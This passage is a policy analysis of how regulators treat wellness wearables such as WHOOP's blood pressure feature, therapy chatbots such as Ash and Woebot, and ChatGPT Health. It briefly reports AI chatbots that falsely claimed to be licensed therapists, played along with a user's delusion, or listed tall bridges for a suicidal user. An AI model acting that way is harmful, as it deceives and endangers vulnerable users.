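The second product estimates blood glucose so that users can see how foods affect them. Its maker warns diabetics and pre-diabetics not to use it, and FDA accepts the stated use as a wellness claim. The product still does not qualify as a wellness product, because it measures glucose with tiny needles that pierce the outer layer of the skin. An optical version with validated values could presumably qualify, since the guidance lists glucose among the values that a non-invasive sensor may estimate.

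The third is a non-invasive monitor for elite athletes that tracks electrolytes, lactate and haemoglobin. It qualifies under the wellness policy if its values are validated, its label limits it to exercise, and it carries a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis.

Under the current policy, a maker's stated intended use can establish that a glucose sensor is for wellness, even though diabetics depend on the same measurement. But a sensor that uses needles is not low risk, whatever the maker says about its purpose. Covington also suggested that AI software that turns glucose readings into nutritional advice might count as a wellness product even though the sensor does not.

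Set against the 2025 letter, the new text reverses some of FDA's objections to WHOOP and keeps or ignores others.

| Objection in the warning letter | Position in the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Estimating blood pressure is inherently diagnostic | A validated estimate can be solely for wellness |
| Coloured gauge with a target range | Ranges allowed, diagnostic thresholds not; colours not mentioned |
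| "Medical-grade" wording | Disqualifies the product |
| Disclaimers cannot outweigh the design | Disclaimers and warnings against medical use support a wellness purpose in two examples |
| People use it to monitor hypertension | Actual use not listed among the disqualifying features |
| False readings make it high risk | Low risk if non-invasive, with validated values |

The guidance still recommends asking, as part of assessing risk, whether FDA actively regulates products of the same type. That factor counted against WHOOP in 2025, and FDA still regulates blood pressure monitors, yet the wrist-worn example passes. FDA seems to have decided that a blood pressure estimate sold for wellness is a different type of product from a blood pressure monitor. If so, the maker's stated purpose now affects how FDA assesses risk as well as intent.

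### How accurate does a wellness estimate have to be?

Validation is now the main protection against false reassurance. The guidance gives manufacturer testing and peer-reviewed literature as examples of acceptable evidence, but it sets no limit on error, and FDA does not check the evidence before sale. A company that has validated its product also has trouble saying so. As Covington pointed out, the values must be validated, but a claim of clinical accuracy disqualifies the product from the wellness policy.

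The FDA asks far more of companies that apply for clearance. *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), a draft it published seventeen days after the wellness guidance, recommends testing medical products of this kind on at least 85 participants aged 21 to 50, and typically another 85 for each special group the device is meant for, such as people over 50, pregnant women or people with irregular heartbeats. At least a quarter of participants should come from each of three bands of skin tone, because pigmentation may affect the reading.

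A device that starts from a cuff reading, as WHOOP's does, would have to pass three tests. The static test checks accuracy soon after set-up. The stability test repeats the check over the period the maker says the device stays accurate, for instance on about day 14 and day 28. The change test checks whether the device tracks real changes in blood pressure, with large changes defined as at least 15 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) in systolic pressure or 10 mmHg in diastolic.

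The change test matters because a device could do well on the static test by repeating the number the user typed in. One member complained on WHOOP's forum that after they entered made-up cuff readings, the daily estimates were within 10 points of those readings. A single post is weak evidence, but the change test would detect the failure it describes.

In every test, the average error should be no more than 5 mmHg in either direction, with a standard deviation below 8 mmHg. Even that is not especially strict, because if errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 8, about a third of readings are wrong by more than 8 mmHg. A second criterion allows less spread when the average error is larger.

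None of this applies to a wellness product. WHOOP's launch article gave the size of its dataset but no error figures, and WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery* stated that the feature had been tested internally but not independently validated.

The consultancy Hardian Health thinks that people with hypertension will use such a band to judge their blood pressure whatever the safeguards. In *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance*, it argued that validated, recognisable numbers are safer for them than vague wellness scores. This is a good argument for the validation condition and for setting an error limit. Karow was less worried. She asked what harm there was in a person with hypertension getting a rough idea of their blood pressure, when the likely next step after a warning sign is a proper test. That may be true when a reading is too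 high, but a reading that is too low gives the person no warning sign and so no reason to get tested.

### The closeout letter

FDA ended the matter on 17 June 2026. In *Closeout Letter*, Krueger (2026) wrote that the agency did not intend to enforce device requirements for Blood Pressure Insights "as modified". Angela Krueger, who had also signed the warning letter, based the decision on WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling and on the updated guidance. She limited it to the modified feature, so a later redesign could reopen the question.

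The closeout letter is an exercise of enforcement discretion under a policy of not examining whether such products are devices. Krueger did not accept WHOOP's argument that the Cures Act took the feature out of the device definition, nor did she say that the 2025 letter had been wrong. FDA changed its policy, WHOOP changed its product and labelling, and no court ruled on whether the original feature was a device.

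The closeout letter does not list WHOOP's changes. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the changes included new boundaries on the dial, so that nobody would think the feature was classifying blood pressure clinically. Karow had found in January that the company no longer described the feature as medical or clinical grade but had otherwise changed little. On the undated page that mentions internal testing, WHOOP still promises "medical-grade" insights from the membership that includes the feature. That page probably predates the closeout, because it also says that FDA considers the feature an unapproved device. A later version of WHOOP's launch article, *Blood Pressure Insights*, adds hypertension by name to the conditions that the feature cannot diagnose or manage.

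A customer has also sued WHOOP in *Rowe v. Whoop, Inc* (2025), a proposed class action filed in California that November. He argues that buyers paid for a product the company could not legally sell. FDA's later decision not to enforce does not resolve that claim, because it concerns the modified feature and he bought the earlier one.

Other companies are now selling similar products. In July, *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise* (Vargas, 2026) reported on the Signal Ring, a $399 device whose maker promises systolic and diastolic readings without a cuff or calibration. The ring had no FDA clearance, and its maker had not published its clinical results. The wellness policy requires validation but does not require makers to publish the results, so buyers cannot check whether the ring meets the validation requirement.

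## Therapy chatbots sold as wellbeing apps

Therapy chatbots rely on the same US wellness policy as WHOOP's band, but their output is conversation, which can't be checked against a blood pressure cuff as the band's readings can. A chatbot can teach the same technique from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour, to a user who is tense about work or to one with major depression. Its maker can call this therapy or emotional support. Woebot Health sought FDA authorisation for a therapy chatbot, while Slingshot AI sold one for wellbeing, and each company later withdrew a product.

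### Woebot and the cost of authorisation

Woebot Health launched its chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. In 2021 the FDA gave Breakthrough Device Designation to WB001, the company's treatment for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation brings a faster review and closer contact with FDA staff, but it does not allow a company to sell the product. Woebot Health had raised $123 million by the time it retired its app on 30 June 2025, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*.

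Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, told the health news site STAT that the closure was due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation (Aguilar, 2025). Meeting them had been a problem even before the company started working out how to add generative AI to the chatbot.

Few companies appear to complete that route. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind, while app stores offered tens of thousands of mental health apps, most of them sold for wellness and never reviewed.

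The app that closed was separate from the product with the designation. It needed no prescription, and DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* includes a notice that FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's versions for adults, adolescents and new mothers. The company was therefore selling an unreviewed app while it sought authorisation for a related product. Darcy's account is good evidence that seeking authorisation was too expensive for a well-funded start-up, but FDA did not order the app off the market.

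### How Slingshot described Ash

Slingshot AI first promoted its chatbot, Ash, with a medical-sounding claim. In its July 2025 announcement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025), the company offered "deeply personalized mental health support to anyone with a phone". Co-founder Neil Parikh said the company grew out of a wish to ease the shortage of mental health providers, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025).

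By November the wording had changed. Slingshot AI showed the FDA a page from Ash's website saying the app "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders", to replace professional help or to handle crises. ClearHealthCosts (2026) found that in August 2026 the site offered round-the-clock emotional support from an AI whose designers "adapt mental health practices".

In a 2026 presentation for the Society for Digital Mental Health, Coder listed several methods therapists use that were part of Ash's training, including cognitive behavioural therapy, dialectical behaviour therapy, acceptance and commitment therapy, psychodynamic therapy and motivational interviewing. Counsellors may also use these methods with clients who have no illness, so the list does not prove that Ash has a medical purpose. But it does make it hard to tell from the product itself whether Ash provides therapy or support.

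Slingshot's slides for FDA include sample conversations. In one, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder worries about being able to wash their hands on a trip. An ordinary chatbot recommends packing sanitiser and mapping rest stops, which could reinforce the compulsion. Ash asks about the trip and how the user has managed travel before. In another, a user who has just lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The ordinary chatbot names the Willis Tower, while Ash first checks that the user is safe. When asked whether it can act like a therapist, Ash replies that it isn't one but can help with non-clinical challenges.

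Slingshot chose these examples, so they show how it wants Ash to behave, not how often Ash behaves that way. They also fit poorly with the wellbeing label, because to handle OCD cautiously, the developers had to expect users with OCD and decide how the chatbot should respond to them. FDA has not said whether such safety work counts as evidence of intent.

Earkick, another mental health app, adopted the language of therapy after users used it in their reviews, then dropped it in September 2025, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, said "we're not diagnosing".

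| App | How the company describes it | What it does in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | First "designed for therapy", later emotional support and help with stress and relationships | Draws on several schools of therapy; asks follow-up questions when a user mentions OCD; checks for suicidal thoughts and offers crisis resources |
| Earkick | First a counsellor, later a chatbot for self care | Encourages users to see a therapist if they get worse; lets them set up a button to call a trusted person; does not call the police |
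| Woebot (closed) | A nonprescription tool that FDA had not evaluated | Guided users through CBT-based conversations about anxiety and other problems |

A company that labels its chatbot for everyday stress assumes that users will have only everyday stress or that the chatbot will notice when they need more help. Joe Braidwood, co-founder of the chatbot Yara AI, said in an interview with Lazzaro (2025), *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, that he closed his company because he no longer believed this. As Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* summarised his explanation, the underlying model struggled to track changes in a user over time, so the chatbot could not easily judge whether it was the right level of support. Braidwood wrote that AI was dangerous for someone in crisis, not just inadequate.

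### What trials and tests have found

Derrick Hull, who leads research and development at Slingshot, presented results to FDA from a ten-week study of Ash conducted with New York University. In FDA's transcript, he reported that 72% of users became less lonely and the rest stayed the same. Three-quarters felt more connected to other people, half added at least one outing a week, and the average user gained at least one person they could rely on. Hull gave no figures for a comparison group, and some people who download an app at a low point would feel less lonely ten weeks later even without it.

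All four results concern social life, which suits a wellness product. Less than three weeks later, Aguilar (2025) reported on a Slingshot preprint about a 300-person trial, apparently the same study. In the preprint, the company said Ash had helped improve symptoms of depression and anxiety. A company can study symptoms without promising to treat them, but it comes close to a treatment claim if it advertises the result.

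The preprint also reported that Ash's safety guardrails had worked 100% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on how many dangerous conversations occurred. If there were thirty and the guardrails caught every one, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in ten.

Therabot, a research chatbot from Dartmouth College, has stronger evidence behind it. Nicholas Jacobson's team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, found the replies unsafe or ineffective, and switched to conversations written by experts. In a randomised trial with 210 adults, people who used Therabot had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored every interaction and intervened if a reply was harmful (Information for Practice, *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*). The trial therefore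 tested a chatbot with human supervision, which consumer apps normally lack.

Independent testers have reported worse results for products already on sale. William Agnew and Desmond Ong told FDA about a study that tested language models, including therapy chatbots from an app store, on situations that come up in therapy. The therapy chatbots did "pretty poorly", Ong said, and the models as a group did worst on delusions and suicidal thoughts. Some models played along with a user who believed they were dead, and some listed nearby tall bridges for a user who seemed suicidal. The bridge test is much like the Chicago question that Ash handles successfully in Slingshot's slides. Ong did not say which therapy apps the study tested, so his testimony neither supports nor contradicts Slingshot's claims about Ash.

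### The UK test combines purpose and function

Slingshot told British users in January 2026 that Ash would no longer be available, citing concerns that it conflicted with regulations (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*). Coder attributed the withdrawal to regulatory ambiguity, not a safety failure, and quoted the chief executive's message to users: "There isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours". The company had spent months talking to regulators.

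The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had published guidance on such products before Ash went on sale. MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, now in a July 2026 version, classifies a product as a medical device if it has both a medical purpose and enough functionality.

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as monitoring, treating or teaching coping skills, and targets symptoms at a level that a clinician could diagnose or would consider relevant. The maker does not have to name an illness. An app for worry or low mood qualifies if its materials imply that its users could include people with an anxiety disorder or depression.

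The functionality test separates simple software from complex software. Storing a diary, passing on a message or showing a fixed chapter of advice counts as low functionality. Adding up the score on a standard depression questionnaire can also count as low, if user studies show that a typical person could spot a wrong score without a calculator. Interactive or personalised output, calculations that users cannot easily check and any processing with AI count as high functionality. The MHRA puts an "AI coach / companion / therapist" in the high group, along with even a generative AI chatbot that only signs users up. Any AI chatbot therefore passes the test, and its regulatory status depends entirely on its purpose.

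The maker's wording strongly affects whether a product counts as a medical device. In one MHRA example, a product that supports the treatment of poor sleep is outside the medical device rules if it is only for wellbeing and for sleep problems below the clinical level. The rules do apply if its maker says the poor sleep may be part of insomnia or depression. MHRA also considers how a product is promoted and used. In another example, a product's website mentions only wellbeing, but its social media posts suggest that it lowers the risk of depression, or family doctors regularly recommend it to patients with moderate depression. The maker must then either treat the product as a medical device or remove the medical suggestions and make sure that nobody recommends or uses it for a medical purpose.

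The European definition depends only on the maker's own materials. MHRA starts with those materials but suggests checking them against how typical users understand and use the product. A maker can easily edit its website but has much less control over what doctors recommend. MHRA counts it as one sign of medical purpose if an app includes a depression or anxiety questionnaire and lets people continue whatever they score, so such an app might have to turn away the users with the worst symptoms to stay outside the rules.

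Ash would probably have met the medical purpose test at its launch, when Slingshot was calling it an AI designed for therapy and offering it to anyone with a phone. It is less clear whether Ash met the test after the wording changed, so the chief executive had a point about wellbeing products. Slingshot could have sought to sell Ash as a medical device, but the process would have been demanding. Great Britain still classifies software under older rules, which allow makers of some therapy software to certify it themselves. Northern Ireland applies the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which nearly all mental health software that counts as a device needs approval from a notified body. Because many app stores treat the United Kingdom as one market, the MHRA tells makers who sell through them to meet both sets of rules.

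MHRA has since stated more explicitly that makers cannot rely on wording or disclaimers alone to establish a product's purpose. The recommendation came from its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies try out regulatory approaches with the agency. Makers should demonstrate the purpose with example outputs and accounts of how people use the product, as Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) reported. That would make sample conversations like Slingshot's part of the legal test. However, MHRA has not resolved how to define and enforce the intended purpose of an AI system whose functions change over time, according to its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*.

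For now, the MHRA mostly relies on users to check apps themselves. In January 2026, the month Ash left, it published advice telling people to look at what an app claims to do and whether it carries a conformity mark. It warned that wellbeing products may not have been through the same checks as medical devices. A longer programme, with £2 million from the charity Wellcome, runs until autumn 2028 and includes a separate Airlock for mental health tools (MHRA, 2026).

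### The FDA committee meeting of November 2025

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available generative AI tools. The committee would consider only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. FDA had not authorised any such product, so the members discussed a hypothetical one.

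The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a prescription chatbot that treats major depressive disorder in adults who are not in therapy. The committee members thought it could give more people access to care, particularly in rural areas. They wanted trials with better controls than a waiting list, outcomes beyond symptom scores, and a count of the emergencies that the chatbot missed. They also said that after approval, the maker should monitor whether the product drifts from its intended use.

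FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription. For people who already had a diagnosis, the committee would consider this only for mild depression and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use. It saw much more risk in a chatbot that diagnosed and treated depression by itself, and the most in one that did so for several conditions related to sadness. Members were very uncomfortable with any non-prescription version for children and adolescents. Wysa, a consumer chatbot with more than 6 million users, accepts users from age 13, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*.

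The riskiest version of FDA's hypothetical device is for people who feel sad but have no diagnosis and have not seen a clinician. Many users of wellbeing chatbots probably fit that description. The committee wanted extensive randomised trials for the device, but a company that sells a similar chatbot for everyday stress doesn't need any trials if it stays within the wellness policy.

During the public hearing, Hull urged the committee to confirm that FDA's existing policy is enough for wellness products that use generative AI, and that these products can still count as low risk. He argued that clear labels and reminders already address the main dangers, and that adding generative AI does not increase a product's risk. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, thought the distinction was flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

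John Torous, a committee member, asked Hull how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use. Hull pointed to repeated disclosures before and during use. But Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that people often ignore frequent alerts, and Thomas Maddox, another committee member, argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated advice. Regulators might instead have to adopt a function-based rule that limits what such systems are allowed to do.

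The device definition also covers products intended to affect "any function of the body". Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient asked whether changing a user's emotions or behaviour would qualify, and FDA has yet to answer. If such changes qualify, a companion chatbot could fall under the definition even if its maker never mentioned illness. The maker could still rely on the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software, and a court might worry, as the judges did in the cigarette case, about a reading that covers almost anything that affects people's feelings.

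The committee called for precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness, but FDA has not supplied them. The law firm Sidley, in *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices*, understood the agency to regard general wellness uses as outside its oversight. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA proposes to assess the devices' competence somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians, and to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper is nonbinding and covers only products that already count as devices.

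### What triggers the Illinois and California laws

States have acted on therapy chatbots without waiting for FDA. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) linked the agency's choice of topic to growing attention to mental health chatbots in several states, including Illinois. States license therapists and protect consumers, so they can regulate these products without deciding whether the products are medical devices.

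Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Under the Act, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The Act defines these services as those provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" matters most for wellbeing apps, because a service can improve the mental health of someone who isn't ill. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

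The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". The last exemption makes the maker's description important again. A company might argue that a chatbot sold for self care is self-help material, although it is doubtful that a personalised conversation counts as "material". Rather than test this argument, Slingshot blocked Ash in Illinois and showed people there a message urging them to write to their legislators. Braidwood said the law had made it harder for Yara AI to raise money.

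California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, depends much less on the maker's description. It covers any "companion chatbot", defined as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A maker cannot avoid the law by saying that it did not intend companionship. Ash would very likely qualify, since according to its website it learns from everything the user says. A general-purpose chatbot with a memory might qualify too.

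The law's exemptions also depend partly on purpose. It exempts chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, internal research, productivity and similar tasks. It also exempts video game characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or subjects unrelated to the game, and voice-controlled speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. Operators of chatbots that are not exempt must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These duties are much lighter than those of device law, which may be why California could define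 the product so broadly.

California's AB 489, which took effect at the same time, forbids terms or phrases in an AI system's "advertising or functionality" that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. "Functionality" covers what the chatbot tells users. Agnew showed FDA an exchange in which the companion chatbot Nomi claimed to be a human licensed to practise psychology, and a character on Character.AI that called itself a licensed trauma therapist. Under AB 489, a correct label elsewhere in the app would not excuse either statement. The law does not restrict a chatbot that gives the same advice without implying a licence, so Ash's reply that it is not a therapist is the kind of answer that complies.

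The future of these laws depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though he told officials not to propose overriding state child-safety protections. According to Arnold & Porter, in August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed federal pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law, among the open questions about health AI. Congress was also considering a Youth AI Privacy Act and a Senior Chatbot Protection Act. Families have also sued without relying on the new statutes. Coder recounts that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old whose chatbot had claimed to be a licensed therapist.

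### Do strict rules send people to ChatGPT?

Companies that build therapy chatbots object that strict rules remove the safer products and leave the riskier ones. A firm looks like a medical company when it trains a model for mental health, adds crisis procedures and runs a trial. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot does none of this, makes no mental health claim and faces fewer checks, although many people confide in its product. Agnew cited surveys in which 24% of people who use language models, and 49% of those with mental health problems, had used one for mental health.

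Ash's withdrawal offered a chance to see where users go. The preprint *Generic AI or Nothing* reports a survey of 393 British adults who had used a purpose-built wellbeing app in the 90 days before it left the market in January 2026. Coder gives Slingshot's figures, apparently from the same survey: 27% turned to general-purpose AI and 26% went without support. Few moved to a therapist. Caitlin Stamatis, Slingshot's head of research, said the alternative for many consumers is "ChatGPT – or nothing".

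Jacobson, whose Therabot trial is the best evidence for such products, shares part of this worry. He told the FDA's committee that regulation should account for the widespread unregulated use of language models, and he warned against allowing purpose-built tools only on prescription or only for a single diagnosis.

The survey supports the claim about where people went, but it doesn't show whether they were worse off there or whether the 26% without support needed any. Its figures come from the company that lost the market, and from users who had already chosen an AI app over other kinds of help. The objection also depends on purpose-built chatbots being safer. Slingshot's sample conversations suggest that they can be, but the therapy apps in the study Ong described did badly. Without a review before sale, users can't easily tell a carefully built app from one that merely uses the same vocabulary.

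The objection is persuasive against the Illinois law, which bans AI therapy services however well they perform and gives their makers no route to approval. It has less force against the UK guidance, which lets a company sell a therapy chatbot once it has met the requirements for a medical device, though Woebot's experience in the United States suggests that few start-ups could afford a demanding review. It hardly applies to SB 243, which imposes the same modest duties on purpose-built companions and on any general-purpose chatbot that meets the law's definition. If the problem is that general-purpose chatbots escape the checks, lawmakers can extend basic safety duties to them and still require companies to prove that their treatments work.

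## ChatGPT Health and medical questions put to general-purpose chatbots

People were asking ChatGPT about their symptoms and test results long before OpenAI offered a product for the purpose. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 7 January 2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT for these conversations, open at first to a small group from a waitlist. Users could upload photos and files and connect their medical records, including lab results, visit summaries and clinical history. They could also connect data from Apple Health and from apps such as MyFitnessPal and the lab-testing service Function. ChatGPT would then use this data to answer questions, such as OpenAI's example "How's my cholesterol trending?"

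OpenAI said the product would help people understand recent test results, prepare for appointments, plan their diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. It also said that Health "is designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a 'Dedicated Space' for Medical Questions* quoted a fuller version from the fine print: the platform is not "intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". The words "intended for use in the" also appear in the American definition of a device, so the drafter presumably had the statute in mind.

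In January, OpenAI estimated that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT health questions each week, based on an analysis of de-identified conversations. By July, its figure was more than 300 million. Both figures include questions ranging from how to build a healthier routine to what a lab result means, and OpenAI did not say how many people were asking what illness they had.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the full American release on 23 July, for logged-in users aged 18 and over on free and paid plans. The company had largely abandoned the separate space. Among people with early access, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so the chatbot can now use connected records in any conversation with the user's permission. The July announcement omits January's sentence about diagnosis and treatment, but executives repeated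 it to reporters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice* dates the rule to 29 October 2025, ten weeks before ChatGPT Health. The rule restricts what customers do with the tool, such as running an advice service on it. People can still ask ChatGPT for medical advice as before, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, and the law firm saw the change as an attempt to limit liability. The policy is weak evidence that OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT to give tailored health answers, because the company promotes connected records as a way to get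 them.

Other companies have similar products. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare four days after ChatGPT Health, and it also lets people connect medical records and wellness data, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Amazon's Health AI differs because it is tied to a regulated health care business. In 2024, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives wellness recommendations based on the user's readings. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need a premarket submission.

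### Is ChatGPT Health a medical device?

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health is legally a medical device. They rely on FDA's power to look past a disclaimer to other evidence of intent. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to save the time and expense of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has built no barrier to that use, they argue, the lack of one is part of the design. They also distinguish the product from medical websites such as WebMD, because its answers are tailored to the user's records and so seem more reliable.

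The opposing argument starts from the fact that OpenAI makes no diagnostic claim. It offers explanations of medical information, which people have always been able to look up. Ashley Alexander, its vice president of health products, told reporters that hundreds of millions of people already go to the internet for help with their health and that AI can make the answers clearer. Zegarelli and Herling made a related legal argument in 2023, that a company's knowledge of medical use was not enough unless it also promoted that use.

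Martin and Peile's argument seems weakest where it relies on the lack of a barrier to self-diagnosis. Search engines have no such barrier either, and nobody infers that their makers intend them for diagnosis. It would also be hard to build a barrier that stopped self-diagnosis without stopping people from preparing for medical appointments, a use OpenAI openly promotes.

OpenAI's own statements are better evidence of intended use. The company advertises that ChatGPT can compare a new result with earlier tests, and that its models have become better at recognising when a person may need urgent care. Its July announcement quotes a user with several overlapping health problems, who says ChatGPT connected his diagnoses, imaging results and surgery notes so that he could see the bigger pattern. These statements describe software that interprets an individual patient's data, although OpenAI doesn't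 promise a diagnosis in them. The Cures Act excludes software that stores or displays lab results from the device definition, unless the maker intends the software to interpret or analyse them. Software outside that exclusion isn't automatically a device, because FDA would still have to show an intended medical use.

ChatGPT Health's answers may help to show that it is intended for diagnosis, even though OpenAI's disclaimer says it is not. When researchers gave it the blood results of a fictional 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes, it replied that the pattern was "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", a dangerous complication. Most doctors would call that a diagnosis. OpenAI could answer that the prompt had asked what the results might mean, and that one reply does not establish a company's purpose. But if the product regularly names the likely disease from users' lab values,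 that is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer.

OpenAI's knowledge of how people use ChatGPT is some further evidence of intended use, because the FDA rule protecting firms that merely know of an unapproved use does not cover unauthorised consumer products. People use ChatGPT for so many purposes that consumer use alone would fail the D.C. Circuit's test, which requires almost exclusive use for the purpose in question. FDA would have had a better argument about January's separate health space, where almost every conversation presumably concerned health, though many questions would have been about recipes or insurance. The July redesign makes health use harder to separate from other uses, although Martin and Peile note that FDA can assess one function of a product that has several.

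FDA's usual exemptions do not fit ChatGPT well. The wellness policy excludes products that give treatment guidance or, outside a few permitted phrases, refer to specific diseases, and ChatGPT will discuss a user's diagnoses and medicines by name. The statutory exclusion for clinical decision support covers only software for health professionals. The closest fit is FDA's mobile medical apps policy, which extends enforcement discretion to software that uses a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor, but a chatbot that reads years of medical records does much more than this.

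On this evidence, FDA could plausibly argue that interpreting a user's lab results is a device function, but it would have a weak case that ChatGPT as a whole is a device. No court has considered either argument.

### What FDA's leaders have said

FDA has shown little interest in bringing such a case. In his television interview about wearables on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI's announcement, then-commissioner Marty Makary treated ChatGPT and Google as sources of information and said FDA was "not going to outrun that lion", as quoted in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He said the agency would not try to shut down a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against "major safety concerns".

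Makary was talking about ChatGPT before OpenAI had publicly offered to connect it to anyone's medical records, and his televised remark does not bind FDA. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance FDA issued the same day, is less permissive. It confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to software functions for patients and caregivers that meet the device definition. FDA has not said publicly whether ChatGPT Health has any such functions.

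Makary resigned in May. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner takes over as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The leadership changes do not seem to have altered the policy. FDA asked in August for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, but MedTech Dive still described commercial chatbots as outside the agency's purview after that request. By then FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI.

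A court may consider the product's safety before FDA does. In July a man in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" had delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) the year before. Fierce Healthcare, citing the New York Times, reported that he wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. A product liability claim like his does not depend on whether the product is a medical device.

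### The European and British position

OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the January launch, and the July release covers only the United States. The company gave no reason in either announcement, and privacy law could explain these limits as easily as medical device law. European regulators therefore mainly face the question of whether device law applies to the general-purpose chatbot, which people there also ask about their health.

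An ordinary chatbot is unlikely to count as a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, because recital 19 excludes general-purpose and wellbeing software. The EU's main guidance on which software qualifies as a device is MDCG 2019-11, which a group of national authorities revised in June 2025. Under this guidance, developers ask whether the software does more with data than store, transmit or search it, whether it does so to benefit individual patients, and whether its intended purpose is medical.

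A chatbot that explains one person's blood results would seem to meet the first two conditions. The third depends on the maker's materials, so OpenAI's disclaimer would count for more in Europe than in the United States. The disclaimer might still not be enough, because promotional statements count too. OpenAI said in January that Health helps users "understand patterns over time", and monitoring a disease is one of the medical purposes in the Regulation. An authority would have to decide whether tracking the cholesterol of someone with heart disease is disease monitoring or a lifestyle use.

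The UK regulator, the MHRA, wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a language model is "unlikely to qualify" as a medical device if it serves only general purposes and its developer makes no medical claim for it. But a model is likely to qualify if its developer claims it can serve a medical purpose, or if someone has developed, adapted or directed it for one. The MHRA warned that companies building medical products on language models must meet the usual requirements even if they cannot get the necessary documentation from the model's developer.

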